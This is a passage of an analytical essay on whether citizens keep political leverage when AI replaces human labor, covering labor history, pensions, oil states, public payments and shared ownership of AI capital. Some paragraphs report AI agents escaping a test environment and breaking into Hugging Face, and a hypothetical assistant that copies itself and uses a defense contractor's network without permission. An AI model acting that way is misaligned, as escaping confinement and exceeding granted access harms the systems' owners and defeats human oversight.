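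*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019) reports that movements dominated by peasants rarely brought democratic reform. Ruling classes depended heavily on peasants, who grew everyone's food, but Dahlum and colleagues suggest that peasants lacked the power to change the regime or the motivation to build a democracy. Industrial workers had unions, links to workers abroad and political parties that could coordinate a challenge. Being needed seems to give people power mainly when they can withhold what others need.

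Their comparison of two Arab Spring uprisings illustrates this and its limits. Organized labor belonged to the broad coalition behind Tunisia's transition to democracy, while Egypt's movement relied more on middle-class professionals and ended in dictatorship. Yet Tunisia's elected president suspended parliament in 2021 and has since ruled increasingly alone, despite the country's powerful unions. Dahlum (2023) argues in *Joining forces* that coalitions across social groups should put more pressure on a regime because they combine different kinds of leverage. If so, losing the ability to strike would also weaken every other kind of protest.

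### Scarce labor after the Black Death

Studies of industrial workers can't fully separate workers' power from everything else that changed as countries industrialized. The plague that struck Europe between 1347 and 1351 made workers scarce for a reason that had little to do with politics. In *Pandemics and Political Development*, Gingerich and Vogler (2020) compared German areas that suffered heavy losses with those that lost fewer people. They argue that where enough people died, labor became so expensive that landlords could not sustain serfdom, which bound peasants to their lord's land.

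The areas hit hardest by the plague developed more inclusive local institutions and more equal ownership of land. Centuries later, their voters were more independent of large landowners, and Gingerich and Vogler found significantly lower support for the Nazi party there in the elections of 1930 and July 1932. If this interpretation is correct, a few generations of bargaining power can shape politics long after the labor shortage that created it has ended. That would be encouraging for democracies that enter an AI economy with strong institutions. But nearly six centuries separate the plague from the Nazi vote, and the plague spread along trade routes, so the worst-hit places may have differed from others in ways that are hard to adjust for.

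Labor scarcity after the plague did not free people everywhere. Dittmar and Bosshart found in *Political Competition and Economic Divergence* that cities in eastern and western Germany had developed similarly before the plague but diverged afterwards. Local self-government advanced in the west but not in the east, where construction and manufacturing fell by a third relative to the west. They attribute the divergence to earlier political differences, such as the greater number of competing rulers in the west.

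An employer who needs scarce workers can offer them more or stop them from leaving. Landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually stopped them from leaving, tightening serfdom while it declined in the west. The American South depended on enslaved workers and gave them no rights. Albertus, in *Landowners and democracy*, notes that large landowners have feared losing influence over how their workers vote. Rulers who need people's labor can therefore have reason to coerce them as well as to bargain with them. AI would weaken both reasons, which would be a gain for anyone whose labor others now take by force.

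### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

The need for soldiers may have given ordinary people leverage too. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research suggesting that leaders found it easier to recruit large armies when they extended political rights, and that most European laws on universal suffrage passed around the time of major wars. Leaders may have offered the vote as a reward for service, or as a promise that those who survived would share in what they had defended.

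*Taxing the Rich* (2016), by the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, examines a different concession, heavy taxes on the rich, using tax rates on high incomes and inheritances in 20 countries over two centuries. Countries that mobilized a large part of their population for the First World War raised top tax rates much more than countries that did not. Scheve and Stasavage found no comparable effect from rising inequality or from extending the vote to poorer people, so the vote alone was evidently not enough to bring about heavy taxes on the rich.

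Scheve and Stasavage think governments that fought with mass armies taxed the rich heavily for reasons of fairness. When a government sends poor men to the trenches while factory owners profit from war contracts, many people accept that the owners should pay more. On this account, service gave people a moral claim as well as the leverage of threatening to desert, and soldiers don't lose that claim as soon as they leave the army. Wars also cost a great deal, which would raise taxes in any case, but Scheve and Stasavage answer that governments had paid for many earlier wars without taxing the rich so heavily.

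Technology has already reduced the need for mass armies. Scheve, Stasavage and Massimiliano Onorato argued in 2014 that railways made such armies practical and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and most European countries ended theirs after the Cold War, though a few have since brought it back. The top American income tax rate has fallen from 94 percent at the end of the Second World War to 37 percent today. Their argument would predict this decline, though many other things contributed to it. None of these countries took the vote away from the men it no longer drafted.

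The end of the draft is therefore a partial test of what happens when a government stops needing its people. A concession that depended on mass service faded over several decades, while the vote survived. But these governments still needed their people as workers and taxpayers, so they had lost only one reason to grant concessions.

### Democracy without the conditions that produced it

Some writers on AI use such findings to argue that modern democracy may be temporary. Dictatorship was the normal form of government for most of the five thousand years since states appeared, and democracy has been spreading for only about two centuries. Democracy lasted about as long in Athens and some other Greek cities before it ended, so the modern trend is weak evidence that democracy will last.

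On this account, industrialization made democracy less frightening to elites. Voters could divide up an estate more easily than a car factory, and the factory's owners could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Public schools, which voters wanted, also supplied employers with skilled workers. Cities and mass armies made refusing reform dangerous. Full automation would reverse most of this, much as the intelligence curse predicts. Voters who lived on public payments might also demand far more redistribution, since the owners' wealth would have no visible connection to work.

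von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion from a review of explanations for democracy, but doubts that fear of revolt was the main one. Part of the reasoning is that countries with more privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. That is a poor test, since a general strike doesn't need guns and a mutiny uses the government's own.

The historical argument explains why democracy arose better than it shows that democracy would end. Rulers who never faced elections only had to refuse to hold them, while a modern government would have to cancel elections that most people regard as their right, and it would need officials and judges to go along. Five thousand years of mostly poor farming societies are also a weak basis for predicting what would happen in a very rich, automated one. The argument gives reason for concern that automation would put pressure on democracy, but it doesn't provide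 a reliable estimate of how strong that pressure would be.

Economic inequality could weaken democracy even while people still have jobs. Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, describe a loop in which AI increases inequality, inequality weakens democracy, and weaker democracies adopt policies that increase inequality further. Their summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), lists corruption, populism, public discontent and the influence of wealthy elites among the links. A sudden loss of many jobs could speed up the loop and leave society in a new stable state, with much greater income inequality and less political influence for ordinary people.

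The investment boom may already be adding to this pressure. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and increased investment in fixed assets, which gives technology companies a stronger interest in shaping regulation. Like landlords, companies that have invested in buildings and equipment can't easily move them away from a hostile government.

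This argument is more hopeful about unearned income than the gradual disempowerment argument is. A payment large enough to narrow the gap between owners and everyone else should slow Bell and Korinek's loop, whether or not the government needs the people it pays. Many of their other remedies, such as stronger unions and taxes that don't favor machines over workers, would help only while people still had jobs. If jobs disappear, Bell and Korinek want other ways to distribute income and warn against making people work for public support.

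Researchers disagree about how inequality affects democracy. Usmani found some evidence that more unequal countries were more likely to become democratic, which fits the idea that inequality makes the poor angrier. Others argue that it makes the rich more determined to resist democracy. Both effects could exist, but only the first protects ordinary people, and only while they can hurt someone by acting on their anger.

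### People who are supported without being needed

Rich democracies already spend heavily on people whose labor they hardly use, which is the best reason to doubt that political power depends on economic necessity. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) point to spending on the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly, and see no reason in principle why such transfers could not continue indefinitely. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that could take most people's jobs.

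American pensioners are the hardest case for the pessimists to explain. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell showed that Social Security helped turn older Americans, who had scarcely been a political constituency before, into one of the most politically active groups in the country. Better pensions gave them money, retirement gave them time, and the program gave them a shared interest to defend.

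Pensioners' power comes almost entirely from the votes a government would lose by refusing them. In 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration proposed a sharp cut in pensions for people who retired early, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 to oppose it. Congress did reduce future benefits in 1983, mainly by raising the retirement age, but it phased the change in so slowly that existing pensioners were not affected. Pensioners won this protection even though the Supreme Court had ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that paying into Social Security does not give a worker a property right to its benefits.

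Pessimists can reply that pensioners have protections other people on public payments would lack. Pensioners' children work, and would have to support their parents if pensions stopped. Pensioners also paid into the system for decades, so most people think they have earned the money. Nearly all younger voters expect to grow old. If these protections matter, groups on public payments that lack them should fare worse.

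Most parents on Aid to Families with Dependent Children were single mothers. Other voters seldom expected to become one of them and often thought they should have jobs. In 1996 Congress replaced the program with grants to the states of about $16.5 billion a year. It never adjusted the grants for inflation, so they have lost about half their value. Social Security pensions, by contrast, rise with prices every year.

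Supplemental Security Income, a program for elderly and disabled people with very little money, is a closer comparison because many recipients are as old as other pensioners but have weaker work records. Congress has let its payments rise with prices too. But the limit on a single recipient's savings was $2,000 in 1989 and still $2,000 in 2025. Apparently, age and need protect the basic payment, but a history of contributions earns people more respect.

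British policy in the 2010s supports part of the reply but undermines the idea that people's labor protects them. From 2016 to 2020 the government froze most benefits for people of working age, many of whom had jobs, while it raised the state pension by at least 2.5 percent a year, so the group whose labor the economy needed more did worse. Pensioners voted at higher rates, and younger voters could look forward to the same pension, so voting and shared expectations seem to have mattered more than usefulness at work.

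### How long the protection might last

If AI did nearly all the work, some of the protections pensioners have now would weaken, while another would grow stronger. Recipients would no longer have working children to complain on their behalf. The first generation could still point to decades of work and taxes, but their grandchildren could not. Shared expectations would become stronger because voters would already be living on the payment, and few could dismiss other recipients as people who ought to get a job.

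Today's pensions, though, come from millions of workers who also vote, whereas in an AI economy the money might come from a small number of owners. Trammell and Ho's argument depends on why those owners would keep paying. They point out that a rich person who evades tax today faces a legal system that other people's taxes fund. Those people keep paying because they would face the same treatment if they stopped. Economists call such a pattern an equilibrium when nobody can gain by being the only one to change.

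Suppose 100 owners each pay $1 billion a year towards everyone else's income, and anyone who stops loses $3 billion in fines. No owner gains by stopping alone. But if most of them agreed to stop together, and to stop enforcing the fines, each would save $1 billion. Paying nothing would then also be an equilibrium, since an owner who kept paying alone would only lose money. And 100 owners can reach such an agreement more easily than 100 million taxpayers can.

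Trammell and Ho recognize this weakness. They describe a world in which robot owners support everyone else without any government policy requiring it. Each owner does so only because they expect the other owners to punish anyone who doesn't. This arrangement could last indefinitely, but a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end it, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. They therefore understand why people might want a stronger guarantee, such as some control over the capital itself.

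Democracy makes the arrangement sturdier, because voters can punish a government that lets owners stop paying. Greece shows how that protection can fail. Its pensioners had votes, relatives of working age and long records of contributions when the country could no longer borrow normally in 2010. Foreign lenders made spending cuts a condition of their rescue loans, and successive governments cut pensions repeatedly. Voters threw out the parties that had made the cuts, but the next government needed the loans too. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies could face a similar choice between its voters and those companies.

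## Which findings carry over to an economy run by AI

All the evidence so far comes from economies that run on human work. Even in Kuwait, where citizens hold few of the private-sector jobs, noncitizens do the work. Labor-replacing AI would end this reliance on human work. It would also make unearned income the main income of most people, perhaps for life, and it might let governments police their citizens without human police. These changes don't all shift the predictions in the same direction.

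### When nearly everyone lives on the payment

Most people in the cash trials kept their jobs, and the money supplemented their wages. Estimates that people earn between 11 and 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income are therefore of little use here, because they measure how much less people choose to work, and in an AI economy many people might be unable to find work at all. The reassuring finding that employment held up in Alaska doesn't carry over either if, as Jones and Marinescu suspect, it held up because shops hired people to serve customers with more to spend.

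The findings on everyday control carry over better. A woman who can pay her phone bill without asking her mother for help has more control over her life whether or not she has a job, and so does a Finn who no longer has to satisfy a caseworker. The stigma of not working should also fall if hardly anyone works, so the studies of unemployment are too pessimistic a guide. But the power to refuse a bad employer matters little to people with no prospect of a job, so one of the main republican arguments for a basic income would be much weaker.

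People would depend more on whoever pays them, because they would have no wages to fall back on if the payments stopped. They would therefore have a stronger reason to vote against cuts, as poorer American pensioners did, and far more voters would be in that position.

A payment to everyone could also lose value in a way that a payment to 1,000 people can't. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI companies might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose someone receives $24,000 a year and spends half of it on housing and energy. If those prices double and all other prices halve, the same purchases cost $30,000. This person can no longer afford them, and can't take a second job to make up the difference.

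### When it lasts for life

People can plan further ahead with an income for life than with payments from a three-year trial, so the trials may understate the benefits of a lifelong income for personal agency. They may also understate its risks, because recipients who knew that the money would stop had good reason to keep their jobs, skills and contacts.

Political effects would probably take longer to appear, because people who have voted and paid taxes for years are likely to keep some of those habits. The findings on turnout are therefore a reasonable guide to how the first generation would behave, but they become a poor guide by the third.

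The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment. He thinks many jobs will still require people and institutions will absorb AI slowly, as the United States took about 40 years to use electricity well. He expects total leisure to increase, but mainly as a longer retirement after years of intense work, because people who master AI early have much to gain from working hard now.

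If Cowen is right, most people on unearned income would resemble today's pensioners, with savings, skills and a record of contributions. That is the case in which they would have the most political power. But the clearest signs of displacement in the payroll data are among workers aged 22 to 25, whom firms now hire less often. If this continues, the first people to need a permanent payment would have little or no work history, and American governments have treated such groups less generously than pensioners.

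### When machines do the work and the policing

People could keep some leverage even if few of them still worked. Kuwaiti oil workers are a small part of the population, but their 2016 strike cut oil output by more than half. If 5 percent of adults still did jobs that machines couldn't do, they could stop the economy too. But they might not use that power for anyone else, because an employer could double their pay for much less than it would cost to share the gains with the other 95 percent. These workers would therefore protect the whole population only if they felt part of it, perhaps because their parents and children lived on the payment.

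Automated policing would matter even more in countries without real elections. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that the difference arises because rulers who face a credible threat of revolt share their rents more widely.

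A ruler with reliable surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such a government might stop a protest before it began, so citizens would lose even the chance to find out how many others agreed with them. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to suppress a protest, but a machine would refuse only if someone had designed it to. Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, but much would then depend on who controlled the training. This difference lowers the predicted political leverage of citizens more than any other, but it is also the furthest from existing, because police forces and armies still consist mainly of people.

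### Is AI revenue like oil revenue?

Oil production can continue even if the government takes most of the profit. If a barrel costs $10 to produce and sells for $70, the state can keep nearly all of the $60. AI companies currently have no comparable margin. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Perfil's *Anthropic prepara su salida a Bolsa* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's filing for its stock market listing, puts revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. That is an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion, which would fund the US federal government for roughly two hours.

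The company has also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, nearly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz interprets the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. The owner of an oil field can stop exploring and live on the proceeds for decades, but an AI company that stopped investing might have few customers within a year or two.

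Some critics of the intelligence curse conclude that nobody can be a rentier in AI, because competition forces every company to spend what it earns on the next model. Proponents reply that their comparison with minerals is about incentives, and that a company that reinvests everything in data centers still has no reason to invest in people. This reply holds up as a claim about incentives, but a government that taxed only AI companies could still raise too little for a generous payment. If competition keeps profits thin, the gains go to customers as lower prices, or to whoever owns the land, power stations and chip factories.

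Fierce competition among AI companies may not last. One company could pull ahead and charge what it liked, which would make AI revenue much more like oil revenue. Unlike oil, AI as a whole won't run out, though a single company can lose its market. Countries whose oil production fell became more democratic as their governments ran short of money, so proponents of the intelligence curse expect AI's effects to last longer than oil's.

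For most countries, the more important difference is that foreign companies may earn the money. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil harmed democracy only after governments captured the rents. If Portugal or Kenya bought its AI from companies in California, its government would capture few of the rents. Workers would lose their wages, the government would lose the tax on those wages, and the profits would go abroad. The government would still want its citizens' money, which in principle gives them leverage, but they would have little to give. It could tax purchases of AI services, though only up to the point where firms moved their work abroad. The greater danger in these countries is that the state couldn't afford to pay its people, not that it would grow rich and ignore them.

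Unlike oil, AI can also act by itself. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems have become a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and companies. It doesn't claim that AI is conscious or a person. It argues that AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and filter what people read, with little human involvement, and that this gives them economic, physical and official power, as well as power over what people know and which stories they believe. A state with AI might need few of the clerks and broadcasters that an oil state still needs to write and defend its regulations.

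This makes the oil analogy too mild in one respect, and the analogy may mislead in another. The intelligence curse argument predicts outcomes from what owners will want, so it assumes that owners control their AI. If AI systems pursued their own goals, we could no longer predict much from the owners' incentives. Some critics think AI able to run the whole economy would be so dangerous that unemployment would be a minor concern. Proponents agree that the control problem has to be solved first, but add that solving it would give a very powerful tool to the few people with the weakest reasons to share.

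One objection about timing is that AI-assisted coups, propaganda and lobbying could take power from ordinary people well before slow economic pressures do. Proponents answer that coups and lobbying become easier once nobody needs those people's work, and they treat propaganda as a largely separate problem. Their answer is plausible for coups, since general strikes have defeated some coups. It is less obvious for lobbying, which already works well enough while people's work is still needed.

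Another objection is that most of the worst-governed oil states were poor before they found oil, and leaving a school unbuilt is easier than closing one that parents already use. This objection is hard to answer, and it is a good reason to expect rich democracies to change slowly. If AI makes people very cheap to support, a little goodwill among the powerful is more likely to be enough, but that isn't guaranteed. In 2021 a larger American child tax credit lifted 3.7 million children out of poverty, and Congress let it expire even though the country could easily have afforded it.

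Smith and Waldner's work shows that the research on oil is itself in dispute. Proponents can cite the older theory that a state's sources of revenue shape its institutions, but that theory is the claim in question.

### Control over AI systems today

A population could keep its income and still lose control of the AI that produces it. People now influence AI systems in several ways, some of which depend much more on human labor than others do.

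Governments have the most direct power. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks that year to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict who could use it. This required officials with legal authority and companies that obeyed them, but not a strike.

A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would find it harder to use its power to suspend a model. Suppose these companies paid $3 trillion a year in tax. Shutting down their models for four weeks would then cost the treasury about $230 billion and interrupt any public services that ran on them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. Lawmakers would need enough expertise of their own to notice bad advice,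 even though legislation would not require the general public's labor.

Voters can use this power only in countries that have AI companies to regulate. A bookkeeper in Portugal, for example, can vote in every election open to her and still have almost no influence over a model trained in San Francisco. An Anthropic employee who is not an American citizen called a US-supported effort to control the pace of AI "existential" for the freedom and prosperity of other countries.

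A plaintiff doesn't have to be economically useful to go to court. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The case is undecided, but it shows that an elected government can take a leading AI company to court over what its systems did.

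It helped that everyone knew whose agents they were. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, explain why this may become unusual. They imagine a home assistant that copies itself seventeen times to fix a slow internet connection, consults AI from several companies and ends up using a defense contractor's network without permission. By the time the police arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection. A court can't make anyone pay until it knows which AI acted and who was responsible for it.

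Arbel and colleagues propose that AI agents act through registered companies, which the agents would run and identifiable humans would own. Anyone an agent harmed could then sue the company and trace its owners. This would make courts more useful, but it would also get people used to companies that hold property and make contracts with no human staff. Courts would still need a government that obeys their rulings, as Kuwait's experience shows.

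Government purchasing depends on who funds the treasury, and it serves the aims of the government in power. When Anthropic asked the Pentagon to rule out using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The Pentagon, as the buyer, was trying to remove a limit on the technology that many citizens might have wanted to keep.

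People without jobs could keep much of their influence as consumers if the payments they received were large enough. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, which gives companies a strong reason to provide what people want. But a boycott threatens a shop more than a company that sells mainly to other businesses. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) lists Anthropic's reliance on large customers, who may leave, among the risks to its stability. If AI companies sold mostly to other automated companies, household spending would matter less to them even if it never fell.

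### What staff at AI companies can still refuse to do

The influence of AI companies' own employees depends more on labor than the other forms do. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 in early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

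Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted the tools prepared and did not call for a slowdown at that point. Nor did they threaten to stop work. They turned to the government because, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company can risk slowing down alone. Because executives were among the signers, the letter is also weak evidence of what staff could force their employers to do.

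In September 2026, Claude was writing over 90 percent of the code contributed at Anthropic, according to a company filing reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The share had been in the low single digits in February 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Engineers contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and more than 45 times as much in the third quarter.

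Lines of code are a poor measure of the bargaining power of Anthropic's engineers, so AI writing nine-tenths of the code doesn't mean they have lost nine-tenths of that power. The Decoder cautions that the real gain in productivity is unclear. Amodei argues in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* that a company in this position usually needs "just as many software engineers", who do the hardest tenth of the work or supervise the AI.

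Automation may increase the leverage of AI companies' employees for a while. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers and each supervises agents that do the work of 40 people. If 200 engineers walk out, the company loses the work of 8,000 people. Once AI can supervise the agents, the company would lose almost nothing in the same walkout. These employees may therefore have more power now than they ever had or will have again. How long that lasts is uncertain, but *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic regards a drastic acceleration of AI progress as "imminent".

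Legal rights could outlast this leverage. Under the ownership structure described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, while an independent trust elects a majority of the board. Employees get a class of shares that can vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz interprets this to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That power doesn't depend on anyone writing code, but if a company needs fewer employees, very few people could end up holding it.

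### Persuasion and the value of a vote

If labor loses its value, people will have to rely more on elections to protect them. How well elections do this depends partly on whether voters can form their own opinions, and AI is already very good at changing minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

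Covert influence looks much weaker so far. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot quietly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the policy came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

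These results give more reason to worry about open persuasion by whoever can afford to argue with millions of people than about secret manipulation. An AI company that wanted lower taxes could make its case to every voter individually. But citizens could use the same tools to understand a budget or find others who share a grievance, which would help them organize, one of the hardest parts of pressuring a government. Persuasion would harm citizens' political leverage most if a few companies controlled the systems that nearly everyone consulted.

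### Predictions

The predictions below are for a rich country that starts with working elections and courts, where AI does most paid work and most adults live mainly on a regular public payment that covers their needs. They would be more pessimistic for a dictatorship or for a country whose AI revenue goes abroad.

The most certain predictions are those where randomized trials measured something close to the outcome and the result doesn't depend on other people having jobs. Predictions about organizing are less certain because hardly anyone in the trials lived in a place without work. For political leverage, evidence from oil states and the history of labor and armies supports the predicted direction of the effect, and the cost-of-refusal model shows why losing several sources of pressure together could matter more than losing one. But no rich democracy has stopped needing its people, so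 any estimate of the effect's size is close to a guess.

| Outcome | Predicted direction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agency: private choices such as where and with whom to live | Up for people who had low or insecure wages; mixed for those who had good jobs | Moderate | People on an adequate, unconditional payment report less control over their lives than similar people in low-paid work |
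| Personal agency: routine, purpose and social contact | Down for people with little to do outside work, though less than unemployment lowers them today | Low to moderate | Adults who have never had a job report as much purpose and company as employed people with the same income |
| Civic participation: voting | Little change in the first generation; unknown after that | Moderate | Turnout among displaced workers on secure payments rises or falls by more than 5 percentage points compared with similar people who kept their jobs |
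| Civic participation: organizing and watching how government spends money | Up on the payment itself, down on most other matters | Low | People without jobs join groups, attend meetings and follow public spending as much as workers do |
| Political leverage: over the size of the payment | Holds while losing an election still removes a government | Moderate in the short run, low over decades | Governments make deep, unpopular cuts to the payment and keep winning fair elections |
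| Political leverage: over the rest of government and over AI systems | Down, and much further if machines replace soldiers and police | Moderate on direction, low on size | Governments that get most of their revenue from AI companies repeatedly impose costly limits on them because voters demand it |

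## How the form of the payment affects who holds power

A government usually needs only a parliamentary majority to cut a payment from its own budget. If citizens' income comes from shares they own, the government has to tax or seize their property to reduce that income. Many writers on AI therefore propose giving people assets as well as cash, or instead of it, hoping that ownership will protect them once their work no longer does.

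### From cash to capital

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income. Philanthropy gives them none. Basic income gives them a little, since they elect the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a government owns, can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Universal basic capital puts the shares in citizens' own names, so that they vote and receive dividends directly. Capital that each owner can physically switch off ranks highest. The ranking omits basic services, such as free housing and food, which belong next to basic income because parliament funds both.

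| Form | Who can stop it, and how | What citizens could do | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donor, once existing promises run out | Shame the donor or look for another | Cash trials that lasted a few years |
| Basic income | Parliament, by changing a law or a budget | Protest, and vote the government out | Pensions; cash payments in Iran |
| Basic services | Parliament, by cutting budgets; officials, by tightening the rules | The same, and staff can strike while the staff are human | Schools and health care in many countries |
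| Sovereign wealth fund | Parliament, by changing how much the fund pays out or to whom | The same, and sue if a constitution protects the payout | Alaska and Norway |
| Universal basic capital | Company boards, by cutting dividends; parliament, by taxing them | Vote as shareholders, sell, or sue over confiscation | Privatization in eastern Europe; Alaska Native corporations |
| Capital with an off switch | Anyone who can seize the switch or work around it | Switch it off | None |

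Trammell and Ho write that a fund or basic capital "unambiguously confers more control" than universal basic income. But that control doesn't necessarily make a payment safer. American pensioners control none of the capital behind Social Security, yet organized voters and automatic increases have protected their income better than a large fund has protected Alaska's dividend.

### Halving the same payment in three ways

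Suppose a country of 10 million people pays each citizen $12,000 a year, and a new government wants to cut this to $6,000 and save $60 billion.

If the money is a transfer, the government can cut it in the next budget, and once parliament passes that budget, monthly payments could fall from $1,000 to $500 within weeks. Citizens can protest, but the next election may be years away, and courts are unlikely to help unless the law gives people a right to the money. A government could also avoid the fight by never raising the payment. At 3 percent inflation, a fixed payment loses half its value in about 23 years. In late 2010, Iran's government began paying nearly every citizen 455,000 rials a month, then worth roughly $45, to make up for higher energy prices. It left the amount unchanged for more than a decade, and inflation eroded most of its value.

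A country might pay the money as a dividend from a $3 trillion fund that distributes 4 percent a year. If an ordinary law sets that rate, parliament can lower it to 2 percent as easily as it can cut a transfer. If the constitution sets it, the government may need two-thirds of parliament or a referendum to change it, so citizens can stop the cut before they lose any money. After a cut to 2 percent, the undistributed $60 billion a year stays in the fund unless the government spends it, and a later parliament could give it back.

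If each citizen instead owns $300,000 worth of voting shares that pay 4 percent, parliament has no budget payment to cut, but it can tax dividends at 50 percent by the same simple majority and order companies to withhold the tax. Citizens then receive $6,000, the same as after a cut to the transfer. Selling the shares wouldn't help much, because buyers who expect to pay the tax would offer less for them.

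Share ownership gives citizens allies, because a tax on all dividends would also hit pension funds and wealthy investors, who would fight it. A tax on citizens' shares alone would be easier to challenge in court. But shares also give a company's board power over citizens' income, since it can halve the dividend without asking parliament. If the company needs the cash for more data centers, shareholders who live on their dividends may be outvoted by investors who don't.

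### Whether people keep their shares and use them

People who received cash could buy shares themselves, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might provide capital instead: people may save too little, concentrated ownership may endanger everyone else, and a government can do some of the investing more cheaply. The second reason is also the best argument against letting people sell their shares, because selling to a billionaire makes other people less safe as well as the seller.

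Eastern Europe tried something similar in the 1990s. Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for cash at a time of very high inflation, and managers ended up controlling much of Russian industry. In Czechoslovakia's first round of voucher privatization, people placed about 70 percent of their voucher points with investment funds. Banks in which the state still had large stakes ran many of the biggest funds, and some other fund managers stripped assets from the companies they controlled. These cases show that equal ownership at the start doesn't keep control widely spread, though they probably exaggerate what would happen in a rich country today, because the gifts were small and one-off and the countries had little financial regulation.

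A ban on selling shares can work for a long time. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims partly by giving nearly 80,000 people shares in new corporations, which received about 44 million acres. The law banned sales of the shares for twenty years. Before the ban ran out, Congress extended it for each corporation until its shareholders vote to lift it. These shareholders have kept the right to elect their boards, though they also had ties to the land and to each other that owners of AI shares would lack.

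Citizens may keep their shares but not vote them. Alon Brav, Matthew Cain and Jonathon Zytnick found that individual American investors vote only about a third of the shares they own. If citizens owned 60 percent of an AI company and voted a third of their shares, and other investors voted nine-tenths of the remaining 40 percent, those investors would cast almost two-thirds of the votes.

Citizens could leave the voting to a fund, but then the fund's managers gain the power. The newest American law of this kind, a 2025 tax law, leaves the voting to funds from the start. The federal government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and families could begin adding money in July 2026. The accounts hold funds that track American stocks, so fund companies will normally vote the shares. At 7 percent growth a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 by age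 eighteen, and paying out 4 percent of that would provide about $135 a year.

Legal title also protects owners only as long as the government upholds it. In late 2010 Hungary's government told about 3 million people with private pension accounts to move their savings to the state or lose future rights to a state pension. About 97 percent complied, and the governing party won the next election. American courts would probably be a stronger obstacle to such a transfer, because the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property. But the Constitution still lets the government tax income from property, as in the example of the halved dividend.

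### Capital with an off switch

Trammell and Ho's most extreme proposal is meant to make ownership effective without a court. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment, with a device that lets them direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. Citizens could then withhold their equipment instead of their labor. In a country where 10 million citizens owned equal shares of the computing power, a million of them could switch off a tenth of it.

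A shutdown would hardly affect a company with 15 percent spare capacity. Protesters would also give up their own income, and they would still need to find a way to act together. A government willing to jail strikers could also jail these owners or order companies to bypass the switches. The case for the switches rests entirely on the analogy with strikes, and Trammell and Ho offer the idea mainly to illustrate what tangible control over capital would mean. They acknowledge the immense risks of building ways to destroy critical infrastructure.

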